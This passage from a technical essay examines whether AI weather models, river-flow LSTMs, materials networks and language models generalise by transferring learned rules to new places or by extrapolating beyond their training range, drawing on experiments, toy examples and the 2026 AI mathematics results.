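The noTC models seem to return to familiar intensities by drifting toward the average rather than by extrapolating in a straight line. The balance between wind and pressure in a cyclone contains the square of the wind speed, so a straight line would underestimate the pressure force, but not by much. At 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20° latitude, winds of 80 metres per second need a pressure force of 0.132 metres per second squared. Extending the slope of the relation from 50 metres per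 second gives 0.114, which is 14% too low. The noTC forecasts missed by more than this shortfall would suggest, since they made growing storms weaken.

The resemblance is still not an explanation, because Kang and colleagues did not study networks that take their own output as the next input. The constant also depends on what a network predicts. If the network predicts the change over six hours instead of the new state, drifting toward the average would mean predicting almost no change, and a strong storm would stay strong.

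Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, offer a formula meant for weather models. If an event exceeds the training maximum by δ, they expect an average error of about

−αδ

where α is the true slope at the edge of the data minus the slope that the model learned there. In the toy example of regions A and B, the true slope above an inflow of 10 is 3, and a model trained on region A alone learns a slope of 1. At an inflow of 25, δ is 15 and the error is −2 × 15 = −30, which is indeed the difference between 25 and 55.

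Their argument that α is always positive is weaker. They reason that training on squared error pulls predictions towards the average, which makes the learned slope too shallow. But if rain levelled off above an inflow of 10, the learned slope would be too steep, α would be negative and the model would predict too much rain.

Garg and colleagues' evidence from ten AI models is also mixed. Aurora's five-day forecasts underestimated heat by about 0.28 standard deviations more for each additional standard deviation of heat. AIFS showed almost no such trend for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but its slope (α) was about 0.44 for two cold spells in the United States. The study selected places where the weather turned out more than two standard deviations from normal. Many such values lie inside the training range, and selecting them by outcome reintroduces the forecaster's dilemma, so little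 can be learned about extrapolation itself from these slopes.

### One rule for every place

Translocation has a more favourable starting point. In a graph neural network such as GraphCast, points on the globe repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours. In simplified form, one exchange is

h(u) ← sum over neighbours v of F(h(u), h(v), w(u, v))

Here h(u) is the network's description of the weather at point u, w(u, v) describes the link between points u and v, and F is a small network with the same parameters at every point. When training adjusts F to fit a storm over Florida, it also changes the forecast for any similar storm over Dubai. Convolutional networks share parameters too, by moving one small filter across the whole map.

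Sharing one rule across locations also gives the network more examples to learn it from. A single global snapshot on a quarter-degree grid provides about a million, though neighbouring points are far from independent. This may be part of why AI weather models work at all. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed a method that searches the past for a close match to the present state of the atmosphere. AI weather models manage with about 40 years, and the paper lists translocation among several likely reasons.

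The Dubai storm need not be new to the shared rule F, because similar inputs had occurred elsewhere. The network can forecast it by interpolating, which networks do well. A global gray swan has inputs outside the range of F's training data, where F's output may follow a line, drift to a constant or do something else. The same network can therefore succeed at translocation and fail at extrapolation.

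### What can block the transfer

Shared parameters do not guarantee shared behaviour, because a network can treat places differently if its inputs reveal where it is. Let s be 1 in region A and 0 in region B, and suppose a network has learned

R = m + 2 max(0, m − 10 − ws)

where m and R are again inflow and rain, and w is the weight on location. With w = 0, the bend comes at an inflow of 10 in both regions, and the forecast for an inflow of 25 in region A is the correct 55. With w = 20, the bend in region A moves to 30 and the forecast is 25. As before, both versions fit all the training data.

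Training may nevertheless favour the first version. A negative w would put region A's bend below 10 and cause errors there, which training would correct. A positive w causes no errors for training to correct. Networks usually start with small weights. If w starts at 0.1 and stays there, the forecast is 54.8, and the rule transfers almost perfectly. Real networks have many units that can combine in other ways, so this example shows only how transfer could happen without any evidence from region A. Xu and colleagues describe a similar gap in image data, where camels might appear only in deserts. A network then has no examples from which to learn whether the sand matters.

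Some designs go further and give different places their own parameters. Pangu-Weather, for example, has an "Earth-specific" bias that varies with position. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by To and colleagues in which this bias was not crucial to the model's performance. But that experiment concerned general accuracy, and both versions of the toy network are equally accurate on ordinary days. A test of transfer would have to compare models with and without the bias on storms new to a region.

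Removing all information about location would cause other errors, because some relations really do change from place to place. The Coriolis parameter is

f = 2Ω sin φ

where Ω is the Earth's rotation rate and φ is latitude. It is about 0.00005 per second at 20° north and −0.00005 at 20° south. Winds therefore circle a low anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere and clockwise in the southern. A network that learned only from northern lows, and had no clue to the hemisphere, would predict southern winds in the wrong direction. In practice, the winds in the starting state usually provide the clue.

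At 50° latitude, f is also about 2.2 times as large as at 20°, so in the simplest large-scale balance the same pressure gradient supports a wind less than half as strong. Latitude is therefore a useful input to a rule shared across locations. Longitude has no such direct effect on the air, so a network that relies on it may be memorising places or using it as a proxy for something else, such as terrain.

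Transfer can also fail when one area's weather dominates the training data. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that forecast sunshine at sites across Oklahoma. Its errors were larger in the Panhandle, the state's western strip, whose weather was scarce in the training data.

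### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Several statisticians have tried to replace a network's accidental behaviour outside the data with an explicit assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that a function is nowhere steeper, in either direction, than it is somewhere inside the data. For a single input x to the right of the data, this gives

lower bound = max over x₀ of [f(x₀) + s_min (x − x₀)]

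upper bound = min over x₀ of [f(x₀) + s_max (x − x₀)]

where x₀ runs over the training range, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest slopes found there. Each x₀ gives a valid limit, and the method keeps the tightest.

For x² between −1 and 1, the slope runs from −2 to 2. If we assume the slope stays within that range, the bounds at x = 2 are −1 and 3. The true value, 4, lies outside them because the slope has doubled by then. Suppose we use the same data but assume instead that the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, stays within its observed range. Both bounds are then exactly 4, because the curvature of x² is the same everywhere.

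Narrow bounds can also mislead. In region A, every observed slope is 1, so both bounds at an inflow of 25 equal 25, with no apparent uncertainty, although the truth is 55. Pooling the data of both regions puts 25 inside the training range and gives 55 directly. At an inflow of 40, beyond both regions' data, the pooled bounds are 80 and 100. (The method needs a smooth function, so strictly the corner at 10 would have to be slightly rounded.)

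Shen and Meinshausen look for the missing information in the noise. Regression methods usually assume Y = g(X) + η, where X is the input, Y the output, g the curve to learn and η random noise. They assume instead

Y = g(X + η)

so that the noise shifts the input before the curve acts on it. Suppose that g(x) = x² for x from 0 to 2, that the training inputs stop at 1 and that η varies between −1 and 1. Some examples at X = 1 then have outputs close to 4, because their effective input is close to 2. The data already contain part of the curve beyond the edge. Under the usual assumption, the outputs at X = 1 would scatter around 1 in the same way whatever the curve did further on.

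Engression trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs at each input instead of just the average. With unlimited data, it provably recovers the curve g up to x_max + η_max, the largest training input plus the largest noise, so it reaches further when there is more noise. The proof requires the noise to be symmetric and g to be smooth, nonlinear and always rising or always falling near the edge. Most importantly, the noise must actually be added to the input before g is applied. If it is added afterwards, engression produces a straight line in the simple quadratic case analysed in the engression paper.

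Another test of engression used measurements of two air pollutants, with training on only the lowest quarter of the input values. Ordinary regression networks fitted this quarter well, but their predictions scattered widely beyond it, especially in networks with more layers. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range before its predictions began to diverge.

Noise of this kind could help in region A. If the recorded inflow differs from the true inflow by up to 3 units, some days with a recorded inflow of 10 have a true inflow of 13 and get 19 units of rain. The steeper slope would then show up in the local data.

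Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, rescale both variables first so that they follow the same standard distribution. If Y always rises with X and there is no noise, the largest X goes with the largest Y, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. After rescaling, the points lie on a diagonal, whatever the shape of the original curve. The hard part is then to rescale values beyond the record, for which they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chances of such values. With noise, they assume that the median of the rescaled output Y* at a large rescaled input x* is approximately

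a x* + b (x*)^β

where β is below 1, so that the straight-line term dominates far out unless a is zero. Many common noise models satisfy this. Under their conditions, the relative error beyond the data shrinks as the data reach further into the extremes.

They also define extrapolation relative to the sample, not to the full range of what could occur. A longer record extends the sampled range, so an inflow may require extrapolation from 40 years of data but not from 1,000. No such method could find region A's bend from noise-free data that stop at an inflow of 10, though it can make explicit the assumptions on which its answer depends.

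### Is every forecast an extrapolation?

One objection is that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation has no useful meaning for modern networks. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly

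2^(d/2) / d

In 100 dimensions, it can take about 11 trillion training points before a new point is likely to fall inside their convex hull. Image datasets have thousands of dimensions and at most millions of examples, so practically every test image lies outside the hull. Yet networks classify such images very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

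One study addressed the objection that the test should use a network's internal description of an image rather than its pixels. It used randomly chosen subsets of the 512 internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. With 10 features, about 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images (the smallest convex region containing them), but with 30 features only about 1% did.

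In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answered that even a network's features have far more dimensions than the task needs. He compressed the 128 features in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that reduces data to a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and in this smaller space most test images fell inside the hull.

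However, compression can create false interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions make outlying points appear to lie between others. This is less of a concern for Bonnasse-Gahot's result, because his accuracy check showed that the compressed version kept what the classifier needed. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than position relative to the hull did. Consistent with this, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images from a standard collection lie outside the hull but not very far from it.

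Whether an event lies between training examples can depend on how it is described. Suppose the training data contain winds of 10 metres per second from the west and from the south, and a wind of the same speed arrives from the southwest. By speed and direction, the new wind lies between the two examples. By eastward and northward components, the examples are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the new wind is (7.1, 7.1), which lies outside the line joining them, since the midpoint of that line is (5, 5). The day in region A with moderate wind and humidity but a record inflow was the reverse case.

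The best reply to the objection is that range matters in the variables that drive the outcome. In the toy example, rain depends only on inflow. Adding 100 irrelevant measurements to each day's data would put almost every new day outside the convex hull of the training data but would not change how much rain falls. For a network that has learned to ignore those measurements, all that matters is whether the inflow is within the range of the training data.

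The Dubai storm of April 2024 can likewise count as new or familiar.

| Description | Dubai storm compared with the training data |
|---|---|
| The whole state of the atmosphere | Outside the hull, like practically every ordinary day |
| Air pressure near Dubai | Inside the range |
| Rain near Dubai | Outside: 60 mm in 12 hours, against an earlier maximum of 33 |
| Rain in comparable storms elsewhere | Inside: up to 126 mm |

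Translocation counts as extrapolation if the description of an event includes its location, and as interpolation if it doesn't. The distinction is still not arbitrary, because the physics determines whether location can legitimately be left out, and the training determines whether the network leaves it out. A global gray swan is harder to treat as interpolation, because doing so would require variables in which even that storm resembles the training data. Inputs designed for a changed climate are based on this idea.

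The variables a network uses are difficult to inspect and may not match the physical ones. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) points out that an input between training examples can still lie outside the hull of the network's learned features, where its output may be unreliable. A storm that physicists consider familiar could therefore be new to the network. Experiments that withhold data are valuable because they test what the network can do without requiring researchers to know which variables it uses.

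### Have the models learned physics?

If a network had learned the equations of motion, it could apply them to a storm of any strength. Researchers have tested for this by changing the starting state and observing how the model responds. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) reports four such experiments with Pangu-Weather, each adding a local disturbance to the atmosphere. The model responded in physically realistic ways, though the study did not compare it directly with a physics-based model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a stricter test, which searches for the small disturbances that grow fastest in FuXi and then adds them to the starting state of WRF, a physics-based model. Similar growth in both models would suggest that FuXi's sensitivity is not just a quirk of the network.

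Passing such tests shows that a model responds correctly around familiar states, but not that it will do so beyond them. A model trained only on region A would correctly predict one more unit of rain for one more unit of inflow at m = 5, and would still fail at m = 25. Watson proposed a test that comes closer to checking this, in which the anomalies in a model's input are magnified well beyond anything in the data, by perhaps five standard deviations, to see how the predictions scale. He suggests that smooth changes could increase confidence. They can rule out some absurd behaviour, but region A's straight line is also smooth, and its prediction at m = 25 is wrong.

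Garg and colleagues took another approach, scoring ten AI models on how well their forecasts respect four known physical relations. All ten did best on the hydrostatic relation, in which the thickness of a layer of air between two pressure levels is proportional to its average temperature. This relation is linear and the same everywhere, so it should be easy both to transfer and to continue. Scores for other balances varied much more. FuXi's combined score fell from 0.61 after one day to 0.34 after fifteen. ERA5 itself scored only about 0.55, because the real atmosphere is never perfectly balanced.

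Pangu-Weather departs more clearly from physics in how it handles very small disturbances. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow fastest at small scales and spread to larger ones (the butterfly effect). According to *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025), random disturbances in Pangu-Weather instead shrink sharply in the first forecast step, and what remains forms larger patterns. This is probably because the network compresses the atmosphere into fewer numbers and filters out much of the noise.

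Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on ERA5 to predict the previous day's weather. They applied it repeatedly and got useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward version. Physical equations cannot be run backwards like this in practice, because friction and mixing erase information and small errors grow rapidly.

They trace both oddities to coarse training data, which leave out small and fast motions. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, networks trained on complete data lost the ability to predict the past, and their errors grew rapidly, as in the true equations. Their forecasts also became about seven times less accurate. Versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The 24-hour-step version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version had more realistic error growth but was useful for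 only 2 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, and the errors it accumulates over them may account for part of the drop.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI weather models learn some real dynamics and the average effect of small motions on large ones. An average learned from ordinary storms may be wrong for stronger ones, just as region A's slope is wrong above an inflow of 10. They ask whether the missing small-scale physics partly explains why AI models struggle with gray swans, but their experiments do not test this.

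## Does the same difference appear outside weather forecasting?

Networks that predict river flow transfer well to rivers missing from their training data but underestimate the largest floods, much as AI weather models underestimate the strongest storms. Networks that predict the properties of materials work for most chemical elements missing from their training data but fail on a few whose chemistry differs from the rest. Small language models fail at both kinds of task in controlled tests, although far more capable ones solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

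Most researchers in these fields do not use the word "translocation", so matching their experiments to the two mechanisms is an interpretation. The match is looser in some fields than in others.

| Field | Closest to translocation | Closest to extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | A river without measurements, after training on many others | A flood larger than any in the training data |
| Materials | A missing element that resembles others | A missing element with unusual chemistry |
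| Language models | Known steps in a new combination | Longer texts or more steps |

### Rivers without gauges

The flow at a point on a river depends on the rain and snow that fall on its catchment, the area that drains to that point. Hydrologists traditionally fit a model to each catchment using years of measured flow, but only a few percent of the world's catchments have gauges. In *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023) instead trained one network on many gauged rivers and tested it on others.

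The researchers used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes weather data day by day and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. The network also receives fixed facts about each catchment, such as its area and elevation, but no flow measurements. They divided 5,680 gauges at random into groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the rest. The training data also excluded the test years.

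The benchmark was GloFAS, the global flood system of the EU's Copernicus programme. For floods that occur about once every two years, the network scored higher than GloFAS at 70% of the gauges. For ten-year floods, it scored higher at 49%, and the two tied at another 27%. The network's warnings of five-year floods were about as reliable as GloFAS's warnings of one-year floods. The comparison gave GloFAS an advantage, because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges and years.

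This is close to translocation, because some of the thousands of other rivers will usually have had larger floods than one river's ten-year flood. A random split makes the transfer easier, since gauges near a withheld one may be in the training data. Nearing and colleagues also ran harder tests that withheld whole river systems, climate zones or continents. Even with random splits, forecast quality varied widely by region. The average F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that prove right with the share of floods that get a warning, was 0.46 for five-year floods in the South West Pacific but 0.21 in South America.

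A more recent study, *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), scores overall flow and floods separately. It splits 892 stations into random halves and predicts each half with models trained on the other. The median Kling–Gupta efficiency, a measure of overall fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.60, while the mean F1 score for floods was 0.185. The gap suggests that skill at predicting everyday flow transfers to new stations more easily than skill at predicting floods, although scores for rare events are usually low.

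### Floods above the training range

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) ran a withholding experiment on 531 catchments in the United States. For each catchment, they estimated the flow it exceeds about once in five years. They trained only on years that stayed below this threshold and tested on years that went above it, leaving a 365-day gap between the two to keep test data from leaking into training.

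One study compared an LSTM with HBV, a conventional model that treats a catchment as a set of connected buckets, and with a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the buckets' parameters. The LSTM was slightly better than both on floods with return periods of 5 to 25 years. On rarer floods all three did similarly badly, with typical errors close to 60% of the observed peak for floods rarer than once in 50 years. HBV did badly even though it conserves water, because its buckets drain too slowly for a sudden flood and because, in some cases, the rainfall data contained less water than the river carried away.

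The experiment doesn't separate extrapolation from translocation, because the researchers set a threshold for each catchment but trained the LSTM on all the catchments together. Hydrologists often divide a river's flow by its catchment area and express it in millimetres per day, like rain. Suppose the threshold is 10 millimetres per day for a dry catchment and 60 for a wet one. A flood of 30 on the dry river is far above any flow in that river's training data, but the training data for the wet river include flows of that size. The LSTM's good results on moderately rare floods may therefore come from translocation.

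Data from other rivers could not help the LSTM predict the largest floods. The highest flow it predicted anywhere was 78.9 millimetres per day, while the largest observed floods exceeded 200. In the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods rarer than once in a century, 7 of the 10 catchments with the highest errors had floods above 83.9 millimetres per day, the most the LSTM could have predicted under any weather.

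### Why the network has a ceiling

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, show how to calculate this ceiling. In the last step of a standard LSTM for river flow, the network computes the flow y as a weighted sum:

y = b + W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + Wₙhₙ

The numbers h₁ to hₙ are the output of the network's memory, and they change with the weather. The weights W and the constant b are parameters, which stay fixed after training. The network squeezes every h into the range from −1 to 1, however much rain falls. The flow can therefore never exceed

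b + |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |Wₙ|

A network with three memory units, b = 2 and weights of 5, −4 and 3 cannot predict a flow above 2 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 14. If the largest flow in the training data was 12, these weights can fit every example, and fitting the data does not require larger ones. The network then cannot predict a later flood of 30. A ReLU network has no such limit, because it tends to continue in a straight line outside its data.

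Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of the same 531 catchments, and then one regional LSTM on all of them. Over a ten-year test period, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the ceiling of the network trained on their own catchment, but only 10 were above the regional network's ceiling. Training on floods from other rivers had enlarged the regional network's weights, so its ceiling was high enough for floods that were new to a particular river.

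Part of this difference probably comes from network size. The regional LSTM had 256 memory units, while the single-catchment ones had between 8 and 32, and a sum over more units can reach a higher total. Also, a network won't necessarily predict a flow just because the flow is below its ceiling.

In the same study, Kratzert and colleagues also divided the catchments into smaller training groups. Groups of similar catchments gave better predictions than random groups of about the same size, which fits the idea that transfer depends on shared physical processes. But training on all 531 catchments gave even better predictions on average, so the benefit of more data outweighed any harm from including dissimilar rivers.

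### Extreme rain that the network ignores

Training on more varied data raises the limit on the flows a model can predict but doesn't remove it. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and replaced the rain on some very wet days with the amounts that engineers use to design flood defences. They also tried unrealistically large amounts, up to 1,000 millimetres a day for several days. The table gives flows in millimetres per day.

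| Memory units | Training data | Largest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest flow predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| 256 | Switzerland and the United States | 299 | 194 | 110 |

In every row, the highest predicted flow is well below the largest flow in the training data, so the models begin to fail within the range they were trained on. Only 66 days in the Swiss training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 millimetres, and the rarity of such high flows probably contributed. GraphCast's weak forecasts of heavy midlatitude rain were a similar failure, because its training data included stronger storms.

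The ceiling explains only part of the shortfall, as the gap between the last two columns shows. An LSTM's gates are learned multipliers that control how much new information enters its memory and how much old information stays. Baste and colleagues found that for most one-day storms, the gates kept the extreme rain out of the memory or discarded most of what the memory already held.

In the three catchments with the strongest response, a 300-year storm brought on average 39% more rain than a 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by 6%, and a hybrid model's rose by 51%. The hybrid's larger increase is more plausible, because the ground usually absorbs a smaller share of the rain as it becomes saturated. However, there are no measurements of these floods, and the researchers changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine to match.

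In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly released LSTM from the same lineage as the one Nearing and colleagues had used on ungauged rivers. They enlarged a storm in steps, up to ten times the largest in the simulated weather record. Of the 526 millimetres of added rain, the LSTM predicted that only 35, or 7%, would become runoff. A simple model that conserves water exactly predicted 56% to 100%. The soil in the test could hold at most 320 millimetres, so the LSTM's prediction left much of the added water unaccounted for. The test had the LSTM simulate an average catchment and used substitutes for some of its inputs, so the operational flood system might respond differently. Still, the result suggests that a design that transfers well between rivers can fail when the rain is extreme enough.

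By contrast, the earlier study *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM extrapolated well to the flood caused by Hurricane Harvey, though its success depended on the choice of training settings and rain gauges. This result covers only one flood, and it is consistent with a ceiling, which can lie some way above the largest flow in the training data.

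### Materials with an element left out

Materials scientists train networks to predict a compound's properties from its composition and structure. One such property is formation energy, the energy gained or lost when the compound forms from pure elements. Researchers often test generalisation by withholding a category of materials from training, such as every compound that contains magnesium. Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 such tests on three large databases of calculated properties (*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, 2024).

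Most of the tests turned out to be easy. In one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the elements withheld from training. An R² of 1 is a perfect score, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A much simpler model made of decision trees scored above 0.95 on 68% of the elements. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 on every withheld crystal symmetry.

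Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent atoms. ALIGNN and the tree models receive general attributes of each element, such as its row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A model trained without magnesium compounds can therefore treat magnesium as intermediate between beryllium and calcium, its neighbours in the same column. Transfer also worked with little data. In a set of about 1,200 structures made from only six metals, chromium to copper, the tree model scored at least 0.87 on whichever metal was left out of training.

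By contrast, LLM-Prop, a language model that reads descriptions of crystals, did well on a random test set but was the worst of the models on most elements missing from the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it receives each element as a separate word, with no information about which elements are similar. The LSTM for ungauged rivers likewise depends on facts about each catchment, and could not transfer to a new river if it were given only the river's name. In both fields, a model can transfer to a new case if its inputs describe that case in terms that also apply to the old ones.

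Li and colleagues mapped the materials by the features that a model had learned or received, to find out which tests left the training range. In one database, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well, as did 92% of the materials with five or more elements in another test. Li and colleagues argue that success on such materials shows only interpolation, although earlier researchers had presented it as an ability that emerges in large models.

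The map has only two dimensions and an arbitrary density threshold, so some of this apparent interpolation may not be real. Prediction errors provide a partial check. When oxygen was missing from the training data, predictions had an R² above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the covered region and close to zero for the 87% outside it.

The models failed most clearly on compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, and more training data did not reliably help. In the largest database, enlarging the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen made the error on hydrogen compounds five times larger. But more data kept reducing the error for materials inside the region the training data covered. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets strengthened biases that were right for other elements but wrong for hydrogen.

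ALIGNN consistently predicted energies that were too high for oxygen compounds, but it still ranked the compounds fairly well, with a correlation of 0.9 between its predictions and the true values. The correlation for hydrogen compounds was 0.7.

The parallel with extrapolation is weaker here than in hydrology. Li and colleagues withheld categories, not the highest values of some quantity, so an oxygen compound differs from the training data but isn't necessarily more extreme. They trace the errors mainly to composition, meaning that the relation between chemistry and energy is different for the withheld elements. This is more like FourCastNet's failure to apply what it learned from deep midlatitude lows to tropical cyclones than its failure to extrapolate from weak cyclones to stronger ones.

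### Letter puzzles for language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. This could in principle help a model with both tasks, since a new problem may consist of familiar steps, and a longer problem may only need more of those steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this with puzzles simple enough that they could control everything in the training data.

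The puzzles use two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each example states which operations to apply and shows the result of every step. The researchers trained small models from scratch so that nothing in the test could have been in the training data by accident.

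The models solved every puzzle that used familiar combinations of operations. In the test closest to translocation, they trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and were tested on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. The models had trained on this operation in other pairs, and their intermediate reasoning was right every time, but only 0.01% of their final answers were correct.

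When the models were trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the other, the pattern reversed. They answered correctly every time, but their chains of reasoning were always wrong. Both orders turn ABCD into OPQN, so a model could repeat the steps it had practised and still be correct. A correct answer is therefore as weak a guide to the model's method here as an accurate forecast was in Dubai.

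Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps could not handle problems with more or fewer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

If that holds generally, both mechanisms fail in language models, and the difference between them disappears. But the training data in the test of new combinations was unusually hard to generalise from. With only two operations and three training pairs, a network can fit the data by memorising each pair as a separate task, without learning that the operations are independent parts. By contrast, the weather networks were trained on storms from many regions, and the regional LSTM on 531 catchments. The puzzle models also learned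 the missing combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed.

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem, which limits the expected error on new data to roughly

training error + 2BΔ

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If no test puzzle could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out. The theorem is then consistent with a model failing but does not imply that it will, since the same limit would apply to a model that transferred perfectly.

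Research that Zhao and colleagues cite also limits the conclusion. Cho and colleagues got a model to generalise well to longer arithmetic problems by building the structure of arithmetic into how it encodes each digit's position. Other groups found that models generalise reliably when training and test problems share an underlying structure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a question is from those models' training data.

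They did find similar trends after fine-tuning two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. Both models had given random answers before fine-tuning, so the test again mainly measured what a model can learn from a narrow set of puzzles. It is weaker evidence of how a model combines steps it was trained on in millions of different settings.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

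In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Zvi Mowshowitz, August 2026) lists further results, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a construction showing that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory.

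These proofs show that some language models can combine familiar steps in new ways, because a new proof applies many known steps in an order that no earlier text contains. The letter puzzle results therefore can't mean that language models in general fail whenever familiar steps appear in a new combination.

Whether the proofs go beyond recombination depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are single logical steps, every proof is a recombination, including every human one, because it applies accepted rules to established statements. The question is more useful if the parts are methods, because a mathematician can then ask whether a proof introduces a new idea or applies known ideas in a new place.

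The evidence on the unit distance problem favours recombination. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools already existed but appear not to have been used on this kind of problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Quanta Magazine still calls the result innovative, because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

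This is translocation in a broad sense, but it is harder than what GraphCast probably did in Dubai, where a rule shared across locations could apply directly. The wording of Erdős's question doesn't suggest the distant field, so the model had to find the connection before it could transfer anything.

The results could also be called extrapolation, because the published literature contained no solution to these problems and some had defeated specialists for decades. If the strength of a problem is its difficulty, the models went beyond the strongest examples that people had solved. But human failure is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it also depends on where people looked. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people's belief that Erdős's conjecture was true had probably limited their progress. In another case, Quanta Magazine reports that AI found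 an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible.

Neglect is a less convincing explanation in the case of quantum parallel repetition, another problem on Mowshowitz's list. The problem concerns how the chance of winning a game changes when players who share quantum states play many copies at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on it, which led to some of the work he is proudest of. Specialists would have to compare the AI's proof with everything written earlier to decide whether it contains a new method. Even then, the model's training range would remain uncertain, because developers often train reasoning models on the models' own attempts at problems as well as on published texts.

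A smaller example shows how hard it is to draw the line. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes asking GPT-5 for help with a proof about a matrix whose entries depend on a parameter θ. He needed to track how close its largest eigenvalue came to 1. After a few attempts, the model suggested the function

1/(1 − λ₁(θ)) + 1/(1 − λ₂(θ)) + … + 1/(1 − λₙ(θ))

where the λs are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.5 adds only 2 to this sum, but one of 0.99 adds 100, so the sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue approaches 1 from below. Aaronson writes that the model may have met this or a similar construction in its training data, but that he would have called the idea clever if a student had proposed it.

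He could also check the suggestion easily, which limits what the mathematical results imply for forecasting. A model can try many approaches to a proof, and one success is enough if a person or a proof checker can recognise it. A forecaster cannot check a forecast against a storm until the storm arrives. The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet tested a network's predictions with no way to filter out mistakes, so a model that produced the right forecast once in a hundred attempts would have failed.

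## Which kind of generalisation does a warmer climate demand?

A warmer climate requires both translocation and extrapolation. Many places will get weather that already occurs somewhere warmer, so a model could translocate what it has learned there. The hottest regions have no such precedent, so a model has to extrapolate, as it does for the response to carbon dioxide levels beyond those on record. When AI weather models start from a warmer state, they forecast the next ten days well but tend to drift back towards the climate of their training data. In simulations over decades, AI models disagree widely about how the land responds to a warmer ocean, and some implausibly simulate the land cooling.

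### Where a warmer world has precedents

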